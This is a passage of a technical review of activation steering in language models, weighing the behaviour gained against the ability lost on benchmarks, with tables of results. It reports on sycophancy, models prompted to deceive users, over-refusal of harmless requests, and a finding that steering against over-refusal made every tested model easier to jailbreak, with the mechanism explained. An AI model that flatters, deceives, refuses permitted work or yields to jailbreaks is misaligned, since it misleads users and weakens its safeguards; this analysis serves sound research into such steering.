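At a strength of 2, the model usually picks one of two joyful words. At 5, it picks "ecstatic" almost every time. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens, like "pleasant", become more probable up to some strength and then less probable. Only the tokens with the largest M keep becoming more probable. The probability of the target concept as a whole also keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve. Useful strengths therefore lie between the point where the concept's words become likely and the point where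 one or two of them take nearly all the probability. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, which suggests that the best strength varies by prompt.

To describe the damage, they use cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. For weak steering,

rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · α² · V

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model might produce next, averaged over contexts. Doubling the strength thus quadruples the damage. The target concept's probability, by contrast, starts to rise in simple proportion to the strength, so the first small amount of steering buys the most behavior for the least damage.

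The flat part of benchmark curves may have another explanation. If a benchmark's loss also grew with the square of steering strength and reached 20 points at a strength of 10, it would be 5 points at 5 and 0.8 points at 2. A test with 1,500 questions can't reliably detect a loss of 0.8 points, so the curve would look flat there even though the model had already become slightly worse.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance", but they prove this only for a perfectly trained model. Such a model's cross-entropy is already as low as it can go, so any change makes it worse. In a real model, steering may correct a fault, as when an edit stopped the small Qwen model from looping.

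They prove that under very strong steering, a real transformer's output no longer depends on the prompt, so the damage levels off. Before a transformer computes its output, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If the steering vector is much longer than everything else in the stream, only the vector's direction survives the rescaling. When they steered toward sycophancy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "brilliant", "superior" and "absolutely".

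### How well the theory fits

They tested these predictions on twelve concepts and eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters up to Qwen3 8B. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text matched the predictions best. In every model, it rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then leveled off at large strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and fell as predicted, but when steering was applied at an early layer, the tokens that became most likely often had little to do with the concept.

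The prediction for whole concepts was less accurate. The share of replies that expressed the concept followed an S-shaped curve in most cases, but in some cases the output became mostly punctuation, and in one case the curve dipped partway. The dip occurred because the language model that judged the replies had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil.

That judge also had instructions to count any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A broken model that repeats "laughter" would therefore be scored as joyful. This probably explains why the concept rises with steering strength in the theory and its tests, while Bas and Novak, who used a separate rubric for each trait, saw expression decline.

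MMLU scores also fell as Taimeskhanov and colleagues increased the strength of steering toward evil, but the theory does not predict accuracy. Accuracy falls only when a wrong option becomes more likely than the right one. If a model gives the right option a probability of 90 percent and the next best 5 percent, steering has to shift the odds between them by a factor of 18 before the answer changes. Cross-entropy can therefore rise smoothly while almost no answers change, and then many may change within a narrow range of strengths. This may be why benchmark curves often stay flat and then drop sharply.

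### Attention on the wrong tokens

None of this explains what goes wrong inside a real model. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that training the model trains the later layers on activations from a limited region. Steering pushes activations out of that region only when it is strong enough, and the later layers can then no longer process them properly. The paper assumes this mechanism and fits curves based on it, so it describes the decline more than it identifies a cause.

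Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, have found a more specific cause for one kind of steering. Each attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can look back to, and gives more attention to tokens whose keys match the query. Luo and colleagues studied steering that adds a vector r, times a strength λ, to the queries. This changes the matching score of token j by

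λ · (r · kⱼ) ÷ √d

where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the number of entries in it. If every score changed by the same amount, attention would stay as it was. Because the keys differ, steering draws attention toward some tokens and away from others.

In ordinary tasks, most of the attention goes to a few tokens. With about 250 tokens of context, fewer than 30 received 80 percent of it. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking at a strength of 4 and compared each head's attention before and after steering at each step of text generation. In 31 percent of these comparisons, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percent of the attention, and in 10 percent they lost at least 25 percent. The losses grew with steering strength.

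The steered model's mistakes look like failures of attention. On 100 GSM8K problems, steering toward power-seeking at a strength of 5 lowered accuracy from 75 to 53 percent. In 11 percent of its replies, the steered model wrongly claimed that the problem left out necessary information, which the unsteered model never did. One problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15 and asks for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't answer because the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza.

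To test whether the shift in attention causes the loss, Luo and colleagues picked the 20 percent of heads most prone to the shift. They split each head's steering vector into the part most responsible for moving attention off the focus tokens, called the rerouting part here, and the remainder. They then applied each part alone while steering for truthfulness. The ability column gives the average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K, and the last column gives how often the focus tokens lost at least 10 percent of the attention.

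| Steering in the selected heads | Truthfulness score | Ability | Large attention losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Remainder only | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Rerouting part only | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Rerouting part, lengthened to match the remainder | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

The remainder produced 88 percent of the gain in truthfulness with 21 percent of the loss in ability. At equal length, the rerouting part improved truthfulness slightly less and reduced ability far more.

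Luo and colleagues also tested whether removing the rerouting part helps only by weakening the push, and found that it does not. With every head steered, they shortened the vectors in the selected heads to the length they would have without the rerouting part, but kept their original direction. Shortening the vectors gave almost the same truthfulness as removing the part (64.5 against 64.1), but much lower ability (36.4 against 62.6).

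This is good evidence that the direction of the push determines much of the damage. Steering the queries can act only through attention, however, so some change in attention had to cause the harm. The new finding is that shifting attention away from the tokens the model normally relies on causes most of the harm and little of the useful effect.

It is unclear how much of the loss from CAA has the same cause, because adding a vector to the residual stream changes the keys, the values and the layers' other computations as well as the queries. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their remedy, SKOP, removes the part of the steering that reroutes attention in the most susceptible heads. They report that it reduces the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven while keeping over 95 percent of the steering effect.

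Rerouting may do more harm in long documents, where the model has more irrelevant tokens to attend to. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues hid a fact in a text and asked the model to retrieve it while they steered it to put its reply in quotation marks. The steered model found the fact 99.5 percent of the time in texts of about 1,000 tokens, but 72.6 percent of the time at 16,000 tokens, where the unsteered model found it 97.8 percent of the time. A benchmark of short questions would have missed nearly all of this loss. The experiment covered one model and one formatting task, so the result may not hold for steering toward a trait such as honesty.

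### How many layers and tokens to steer

The total amount of steering depends on the number of layers and tokens steered, as well as on the strength. When Luo and colleagues ran CAA for comparison, they added vectors at every layer and chose the strength that changed behavior most. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 14.0 percent on GSM8K, and from 66.3 percent to 25.0 percent, about the level of guessing, on ARC-Challenge. The original CAA experiments added a vector at only one layer, so the two setups differ in much more than the coefficient.

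Most methods also steer every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether that is necessary. Their method, prefix steering, begins at the last token of the prompt and stops after a set number of tokens, sometimes just one.

In their main comparison, they steered OLMo 3 7B to refuse harmful requests and measured safety on HarmBench and ability on MMLU-Pro. They tried relative strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For each duration, they used a small tuning set to choose the safest strength that kept at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's MMLU-Pro score.

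Steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety gained from steering every token, and the model scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Steering for longer added a little safety but reduced ability further. Raising the strength while steering every token also added little safety and substantially lowered the MMLU-Pro score. Short prefixes often gave a better balance between control and ability in three other models and in tasks such as sentiment and politeness, although steering every token sometimes gave stronger control.

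Brief steering can have a lasting effect because each token becomes part of the context for the next. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering a single token led the model to open with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Steering at the start of a reply also changed how models formatted the final answer to a mathematics problem much later, after all the reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the written text or some altered internal state carries the effect forward.

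Stronger steering can partly make up for a shorter duration. Zhu and Zhu derive how strongly to steer one token so that it has about the same effect on an attention head as weaker steering of many tokens:

strength at one token = strength at many tokens × (total attention on the many tokens ÷ attention on the one token)

If many tokens are steered at a strength of 0.1 and together receive 20 times as much attention as the last token of the prompt, steering that last token alone would take a strength of 2 to have the same effect on the attention output. This calculation is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those tested, but it isn't necessarily the best strength for behavior. Perfectly matching the effect of steering every token might also reproduce the damage.

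Two choices in the main comparison make the size of the advantage uncertain. The tested strengths differ by factors of ten, so steering every token might have done better at an untested value such as 0.3. The criterion of keeping 80 percent of the score also allows a large loss. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that falls from 50 to 40 percent has lost about a quarter of its above-chance score. Even so, anyone who reports a steering strength should also report how many tokens were steered.

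### Why weak steering may not predict strong steering

The loss measured at a few low steering strengths may not predict the loss at higher ones, because a stronger push can have a different effect, not just a larger one. Hewitt's single vector for four tasks is an example. Each strength steers the model toward only one of the tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. This contradicts the common assumption that a direction in activation space represents one feature and the distance along it represents how strongly that feature is present.

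If changing the steering strength can change which behavior appears, it might also change which abilities suffer. A model that keeps its MMLU score at a coefficient of 1 could score lower at 2 because of an effect that was not detectable at 1.

Hewitt found this vector by gradient descent, which adjusts the vector step by step until it has the effect the researcher wants. Hewitt answers the objection that averaged vectors like CAA's may be better behaved by saying there is no good reason to call averages of activations more natural. That is fair, but it doesn't show that ordinary steering vectors switch between behaviors in this way, and the averaged vectors in the experiments above mostly gave smooth curves. The experiment proves that extrapolation can fail, but not how often it does.

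### Do larger models lose less?

Several results suggest that larger models withstand steering better. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, an 8B Llama model's text lost coherence much faster than a 70B model's as steering strength increased. The paper suggests that larger models learn more robust representations. Sprejer and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by 12.1 points on their 70B model and 17.8 points on their 8B model. In Vu and Nguyen's experiments, the 3B models often became incoherent, while those with at least 7 billion parameters did not.

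A larger model can look robust just because the same steering coefficient produces a smaller change relative to the norm of its residual stream. To avoid this problem, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the steering strength at each token as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of the residual stream's norm at that token.

Equal relative strength may not make a comparison fair either. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered a 2B model at two nearby layers. The stream's typical length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The method scales each coefficient by that length, so the same settings pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, where the model's text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the extra force. But the push was about the same at both layers relative to the stream, so layer 24's position near the end of the network may also matter.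 Models of different sizes have different numbers of layers, which makes it hard to choose equivalent layers.

A larger model may also lose less because steering changes its behavior less. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that CAA had a smaller effect in larger Llama 2 models. Its fitted curve for the change in the probability of the intended answer falls from about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. The curve's exact shape means little because it has three adjustable constants and the study used only three models. But if the trend is real, an operator would have to steer the 70B model harder to get the same change in behavior, and the extra strength could cancel any advantage in robustness.

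Other model families don't show this trend. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite in Pythia models, where the average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters but stopped growing after 2.8 billion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) detected no trend among Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers therefore can't apply one correction for steerability to every family and have to measure how much the behavior changed in each model.

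Larger models also start further above chance on benchmarks. In the Sprejer results, the 70B model lost about 20 percent of its above-chance score and the 8B model about 46 percent, so correcting for guessing makes the larger model look even better. This doesn't necessarily mean that steering disturbs the larger model less, because larger models are usually more confident in their right answers. Suppose steering divides the odds of the right option over the next most likely option by three in both models. A small model that gives these options 45 and 35 percent will now get the question wrong, while a large model that gives them 85 and 8 percent will still get it right. The large model might fail just as often as the small one on questions that are equally hard for it.

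Two studies measured MMLU scores for models of several sizes within a family, using the same coefficients for every size. *TopoSteer* (2026) steered each model toward conscientiousness in six ways, and Li and colleagues used the six edits described earlier. The table gives the largest drop in score at each size, in percentage points.

| Study | Family | 3B | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
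| *TopoSteer* | Llama | 0.7 | 1.7 | – | – |
| *TopoSteer* | Qwen | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The largest models did not consistently have the smallest drops. In all three rows, the 3B model lost less than the next size up, but the differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. Almost all the scores in *TopoSteer* are exact multiples of 1/1,140, which suggests a test of 1,140 questions, 20 per subject. If steering flips 10 percent of the answers, a test of that size can reliably detect only drops of about 2.6 points or more. The Qwen2.5 7B result is also doubtful because that model's unsteered score is oddly low.

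A model's family can matter more than its size. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Phi-3.5 Mini tolerated larger steering coefficients than Mistral 7B, although it has about half as many parameters.

Nobody has yet established that larger models lose less ability for the same change in behavior. The idea is plausible, especially for the coherence of written text, where the gap between the 8B and 70B Llama models is large. But studies with only two sizes, such as *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, can't establish a trend. Zhu and Zhu test two sizes in each of two families and remove one confound by setting strengths relative to the stream's length, but they designed their experiments to compare durations. A direct test would steer at least four sizes of one family until the behavior changed by the same amount in each, then compare the share of above-chance score each model lost, both on the full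 benchmark and on questions of matched difficulty.

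## What it costs to steer sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal

How much ability a model loses may also depend on the behavior being steered. Behaviors are hard to compare because many studies measure either the change in behavior or the loss of ability, but not both. Recent studies of sycophancy, in particular, have measured the behavior carefully but have hardly tested for loss of ability.

### Sycophancy and agreement with true statements

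A model can become less sycophantic by disagreeing with everything. It would then do well on most sycophancy tests, which reward disagreement with the user, but it would be wrong more often when the user is right.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested for this by presenting Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one conversation and the reverse in another. A model that agrees with both users is probably being sycophantic. On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, the model should agree with only the correct side, and steering should not change that agreement.

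Buchan took the model's activations just before it replied, averaged them separately for disagreement and agreement, and used the difference as the steering vector:

v = average(before disagreeing) − average(before agreeing)

Without steering, the model agreed with 93 percent of the sycophantic items and 96 percent of the true statements. At a steering strength of 2, agreement fell by 89 percent for the sycophantic items and 14 percent for the true statements. The model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing happened. The side effect on true statements was larger in a separate test of several strengths. At a strength of 1, the model agreed with 78 percent of the true statements and 33 percent of the sycophantic items. At a strength of 2, it agreed with 72 percent of the true statements and 9 percent of the sycophantic items.

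The way Buchan built the vector explains why it affects true statements. When a model agrees that the Earth is round, its activations reflect only a coming "yes". When it agrees with a flattering falsehood, they may also reflect deference to the user. The subtraction leaves the "yes" in the vector because that is what separates agreement from disagreement. CAA has the same weakness if the sycophantic answer in its examples always agrees with the user and the honest answer never does. Adding examples in which the user is right and agreeing is the honest answer might cancel the "yes" and leave mostly deference.

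It is less clear why steering changed agreement with true statements so much less, since the model agreed with both kinds of item about equally often before steering. Buchan found that activations before sycophantic and factual agreement lie in largely different parts of activation space, but the steering vector overlaps equally with both. The activations therefore contain information that could separate the two kinds of agreement, but steering with this vector doesn't use it.

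### Skeptical personas and a withdrawn result

A vector built from something other than agreement might avoid the problem. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays the role and when it acts as the usual assistant. No sycophancy data went into the vectors, but the researchers used some to choose the steering strength.

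They compared the roles with a CAA sycophancy vector on 300 philosophical questions. In each question the user states an opinion, and one of two answers matches it. The main measure was the log-odds of the matching answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's. The table also gives the change in how often the model preferred the matching answer. The figures for the roles are averages over all three roles.

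| Model | Vector | Change in log-odds | Change in sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Three roles | −0.60 | −9.2 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | CAA | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | Three roles | −1.93 | −13.0 points |

Measured by log-odds, the roles achieved 68 percent of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98 percent on Qwen. Measured by the number of answers changed, they slightly beat CAA on Gemma but achieved only 62 percent of its effect on Qwen. The difference between the two measures on Qwen comes mainly from the Judge vector, which lowered the log-odds by 1.70 but produced a net change in only 4.4 percent of the answers.

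Some of the effect on Qwen may not depend on the vector's direction. Random vectors applied at CAA's strength lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.10, more than half of CAA's effect. On Gemma, the drop was only 0.22.

In an earlier abstract, the researchers reported that the skeptical personas, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was right, but they have since withdrawn that comparison. They had tested Qwen on 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false, and scored its replies with a program that searched for keywords. CAA scored only nine of 16, partly because the program missed correct answers. For example, when the CAA-steered model agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, the program labeled the reply as hedging.

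Kelkar and colleagues then had OpenAI's Astra model grade the saved replies by whether the correct fact was visible. The unsteered model, CAA, Skeptic and Judge all scored 16 out of 16. Devil's Advocate scored 13, and its other three replies did not settle the question. The grading was not blind to which vector had produced each reply, and most of the saved replies were cut off at 500 characters.

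There is no good evidence that skeptical personas preserve accuracy better than CAA, and little evidence that either is safe. Only eight of the claims test what happens when the user is right, and a model that rejected 30 percent of true claims would still have about a 6 percent chance of accepting all eight.

Neither Kelkar and colleagues nor Buchan ran a general benchmark such as MMLU. The first test of CAA included one, but its sycophancy vector barely changed how sycophantic the model was. Raj reduced sycophancy in written answers more clearly, but the same settings also hurt arithmetic in written answers, on average across all the steered behaviors.

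### Inference-time intervention

Research on truthfulness has paid more attention to lost abilities from the start. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA 7B, an early open model that is now mainly of historical interest. They trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then kept the 48 heads whose classifiers did best. While the model wrote, they shifted the output of each selected head:

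h′ = h + α · σ · θ

Here h is the head's output, θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is how much activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the steering strength, which was set to 15. The method steers few heads but changes the output of each by a large amount.

On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. The researchers then applied the edit to three other tests to see whether it did harm, and all three scores rose:

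| Test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

The first two tests closely resemble what the steering is meant to improve, so gains on them are not strong evidence that steering toward truthfulness leaves other abilities intact. For each question, the researchers had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer and checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability. An edit that makes a model prefer truth to plausible falsehood should raise this score, even if it damages other abilities.

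MMLU is a more independent test, but the unsteered model scored only about 11 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to lose. Li, Patel and colleagues suggest that the score rose with steering because MMLU's format resembles TruthfulQA's.

Other measurements in the paper do show some damage. Cross-entropy on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48, a perplexity increase of about 38 percent. For Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, perplexity roughly doubled, while the share of true and informative answers rose from 51.5 to 74.0 percent.

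Steering also lowered the share of informative answers, from about 97 to 89 percent for LLaMA and from about 93 to 84 percent for Vicuna. We calculated these shares by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score. A model can always avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", and stronger steering made that reply more common.

Other studies use the name ITI for different edits, which complicates comparisons. Ding and colleagues tested a version that steered the residual stream along a direction found by a classifier, and it lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score. Li, Patel and colleagues instead used the difference between average activations, which gave them better results than a classifier's direction.

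Where an edit acts may matter as much as its direction. *Steer2Edit* (2026) replaces activation steering with edits to individual model components. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, this produced more truthful preferences than three baseline methods did at similar scores on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CodeMMLU (a test of programming knowledge). The truthfulness measure again compares the probabilities of a true and a false answer, so it doesn't show whether the models' written answers were more truthful.

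### Honesty and compassion in a 70B model

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests honesty in written answers on a much larger model. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to deceive users, then tried to restore its honesty by steering. In a second experiment, the prompt made the model cold and dismissive, and they steered it toward compassion.

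For each trait, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations behind good and bad replies. This gave them a direction r of length 1 and a boundary m along it. With ρ for a token's position along that direction, the three methods are:

- **SwFC** adds the same vector to every token, as CAA does.
- **StTP** moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target on the good side: x′ = x + (target − ρ) · r.
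- **StMP** moves every token below the boundary by a multiple of its distance from it: x′ = x + 2α · (m − ρ) · r.

A language model scored honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. Llama's honesty score was 24 with the deceptive prompt and 93 with an honest one. StTP raised the deceptive-prompt score to 77 but caused the 16-point MMLU loss mentioned earlier. StMP raised it only to 62, but lost just 3.3 points on MMLU. SwFC raised it to 75, with lower scores on MMLU and on both tests of written replies.

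This model lost less ability when steered toward compassion. StMP raised its compassion score from 25 to 71 and StTP raised it to 75, both with little loss of ability. SwFC raised it to 78, close to the 81 the model scored under a compassionate prompt, but again lowered benchmark scores more than the other two methods.

Herbster and colleagues attribute StTP's large loss to neutral text falling near or below Llama's honesty boundary. The classifier had learned to separate honest replies from dishonest ones, but exam questions are neither kind of reply.

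The formulas suggest that StMP did less harm to the same text because it pushes hard only on tokens far from the boundary, while StTP also pushes hard on those near it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boundary is at 0 and honest replies average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. StTP's target at the chosen strength was 36 standard deviations above the honest average, which is 4.6 on this scale. A neutral token at −0.1 then moves by 4.7 under StTP but by only 0.8 under StMP at its chosen strength of 4. A clearly dishonest token at −1 moves by 5.6 under StTP and by 8 under StMP.

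The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3.6 27B, where StTP stayed within about 0.6 points of the unsteered MMLU score when steering for honesty. They take this as support for their explanation, because the problem seems to come from where Llama's boundary lies. But StTP also raised honesty less on Qwen, by 35 points compared with 53 on Llama, so weaker steering may account for part of the difference. A direct test of the explanation would be to move Llama's boundary until neutral text falls on the honest side, then run MMLU again.

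Steering for compassion may not always lower MMLU less than steering for honesty. On Qwen, StTP lowered MMLU by about 2.5 points for compassion and 0.6 for honesty, the reverse of the order on Llama. It also changed the compassion score more, from 20 to 77.

StMP lowers MMLU scores less than StTP partly because it changes the target trait less. Herbster and colleagues chose each setting for its trait score, as long as the text stayed coherent, and did not consider MMLU. StTP at a lower strength might have matched StMP's honesty score of 62 with a smaller loss. The methods were closer, however, on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. StTP raised the honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent, and StMP raised it to 75.5 percent, about four fifths of StTP's gain. Given its much smaller MMLU loss, StMP looks like the better trade-off on this benchmark.

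An earlier version of the paper reported that all three methods stayed within about 3 points on MMLU. The revised version uses 112 honesty test prompts instead of 40 and selects different settings, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the change illustrates how much a reported loss can depend on the set-up.

Most of the honesty gain came from steering the prompt as well as the reply. Steering only the reply gave honesty scores of 38 to 42 on Llama across the three methods. Steering the prompt may weaken an instruction to deceive before the model starts writing, which is useful against a malicious prompt but not quite the same as making the model more honest. It also steers the tokens of exam questions. An operator who always leaves steering on would lose accuracy on ordinary questions and benefit only when something pushes the model toward dishonesty.

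The researchers also tested the methods on toxicity, a trait they had not used to develop them. SwFC raised Llama's score for non-toxic replies from 20 to 85 at a strength of 3. On ordinary requests at that strength, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no loss. StTP and StMP raised the non-toxicity score nearly as much, and their preference rates stayed close to 50 percent. This gap is large enough to matter, even though the trait and preference tests used different layers and so don't describe exactly the same edit.

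### Making a model refuse less

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) tested five ways of reducing this over-refusal on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones, then tested the models on 500 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K.

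They conclude that steering reduces over-refusal "without harming general abilities", which is about right for most of the methods. Excluding the SSV method and the Gemma 2B model, the average edit raised compliance with harmless requests by 15.5 points, lowered MMLU scores by 1.6 points and raised GSM8K scores by 1.5. Gemma is a poor test of whether steering harms these abilities, because its unsteered scores were 29 percent on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, where it failed to follow the required answer format.

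The capability a model loses can depend more on the steering method than on the behavior being steered. SSV, which optimizes a vector directly to make compliant replies more likely, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score from 62 to 33 percent and its GSM8K score from 19 to 2 percent, but raised compliance by only 4 points. On the same model, the other four methods raised compliance by 7 to 10 points and lowered MMLU by at most 3 points and GSM8K by at most 4.

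The losses on Llama 3.1 8B may also matter more than Goyal and Daumé III suggest. DiffMean, which uses an average activation difference as CAA does, lowered MMLU by 7 points, and SSV lowered it by 8. Goyal and Daumé III count neither drop as statistically significant. But by the paired formula from Kübler and colleagues, a 7-point drop on 500 questions could be chance only if more than half of the answers flipped. DiffMean raised GSM8K by 5 points on the same model, so its loss appeared on a multiple-choice test but not on a written one.

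The main side effect, which appeared outside the ability benchmarks, was that all five methods made every model easier to jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score on harmful requests that included a jailbreak fell from 55 percent to between 25 and 36 percent, while the score on plain harmful requests fell by at most 10 points. Goyal and Daumé III found that a jailbreak makes the activations of a harmful request look more like those of a harmless one, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests also affects disguised harmful ones.

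Earlier studies that removed refusal generally found that scores on knowledge and mathematics stayed largely intact.

### Making a model refuse more

Adding refusal has reduced knowledge and reasoning more, at least with feature steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024. Among the features active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, they found one that reliably increased refusals. They then held that feature at a fixed value at every token, whatever the prompt.

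| Measure | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Refuses safe prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering at a setting of 10 made the model much safer but lowered its scores by 10 points on MMLU and 12.5 on GSM8K. Raising the setting to 12 increased refusals by only about 5 points and lowered scores by a further 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. At 12, the model had lost three quarters of its above-chance MMLU score and refused about two thirds of safe prompts.

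O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmarks, so the steered model didn't lose points by refusing to answer. Scores fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics. The model chose option C far more often than any other, so part of the MMLU loss may be a bias toward one letter. That bias can't explain the even larger drop on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether refusal itself caused the drop in scores by amplifying a feature for Western philosophy. Doing so could lower scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. The damage therefore doesn't require a safety behavior, and they attribute it to feature steering in general. The experiment doesn't show that steering refusal does no more damage than steering other behaviors, though, because they had no way to match the strength of a philosophical digression to that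 of a refusal.

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar tradeoff. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60 to 80 percent, while its scores fell by 9 points on MMLU and 18 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is less certain because the paper reports the same score, 60.65 percent, for GSM8K and for refusals of safe prompts on another test, and one of them may be a copying error.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. This would avoid most of the loss on exam questions, because the classifier would flag few of them. The model would still perform worse whenever steering was active, including on harmless prompts flagged by mistake.

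More recent methods may add refusal with less loss of knowledge. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests several interventions meant to make models behave more safely, including refusal steering. At the default strength, refusal steering and the paper's main alternatives increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, with little or no loss on MMLU or GSM8K. However, the paper's lightweight interventions lowered pass rates on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on a test of tool calling, in which a model must issue correct commands to other software. The size of the drop varied between training runs, and one design avoided much of it.

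This is one of the few coding results for behavioral steering, and it suggests that steering can cause a loss that matters to programmers but doesn't show up on either MMLU or GSM8K.

### Which results can be compared

The table puts the main results side by side. Changes on MMLU and GSM8K are in percentage points.

| Behavior | Direction | Method | Model | Behavior gained | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
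| Sycophancy | Less | CAA | Qwen 3 32B | Sycophantic answers 84% → 63% | No benchmark; 16 of 16 facts correct |
| Sycophancy | Less | Skeptic vector | Qwen 3 32B | Sycophantic answers 84% → 66% | No benchmark; 16 of 16 facts correct |
| Sycophancy | Less | Disagree minus agree | Llama 3 8B | Sycophantic agreement down 89% | No benchmark; agreement with true statements down 14% |
| Truthfulness | More | Inference-time intervention | LLaMA 7B | True and informative answers 31% → 44% | MMLU +4.5 |
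| Honesty | More | StTP | Llama 3.3 70B | Score 24 → 77 | MMLU −16 |
| Honesty | More | StMP | Llama 3.3 70B | Score 24 → 62 | MMLU −3.3 |
| Honesty | More | StTP | Qwen3.6 27B | Score 31 → 66 | MMLU within 0.6 |
| Compassion | More | StMP | Llama 3.3 70B | Score 25 → 71 | MMLU −0.1 |
| Over-refusal | Less | DiffMean | Llama 3.1 8B | Compliance 84% → 92% | MMLU −7, GSM8K +5 |
| Over-refusal | Less | DiffMean | Qwen2.5 7B | Compliance 84% → 94% | MMLU −3, GSM8K −1 |
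| Over-refusal | Less | SSV | Qwen2.5 7B | Compliance 84% → 88% | MMLU −29, GSM8K −17 |
| Refusal | More | Feature at 10 | Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused 58% → 91% | MMLU −10, GSM8K −13 |
| Refusal | More | Feature at 12 | Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused 58% → 96% | MMLU −33, GSM8K −47 |

The fairest comparisons are between rows that share a model, a behavior and a test. DiffMean is clearly better than SSV for reducing over-refusal on Qwen2.5 7B, because it changed behavior more and lost less on the test. The two Phi-3 settings show how quickly losses can grow as refusals increase. StTP and StMP on Llama can also be compared directly, but neither is better on both measures, since StTP produced more honesty and StMP preserved more knowledge.

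Comparing honesty with compassion is less reliable. Even with the same model and method, a score of 70 for compassion may not represent as large a change as a score of 70 for honesty. The trait that caused the larger loss when steered also differed between Llama and Qwen.

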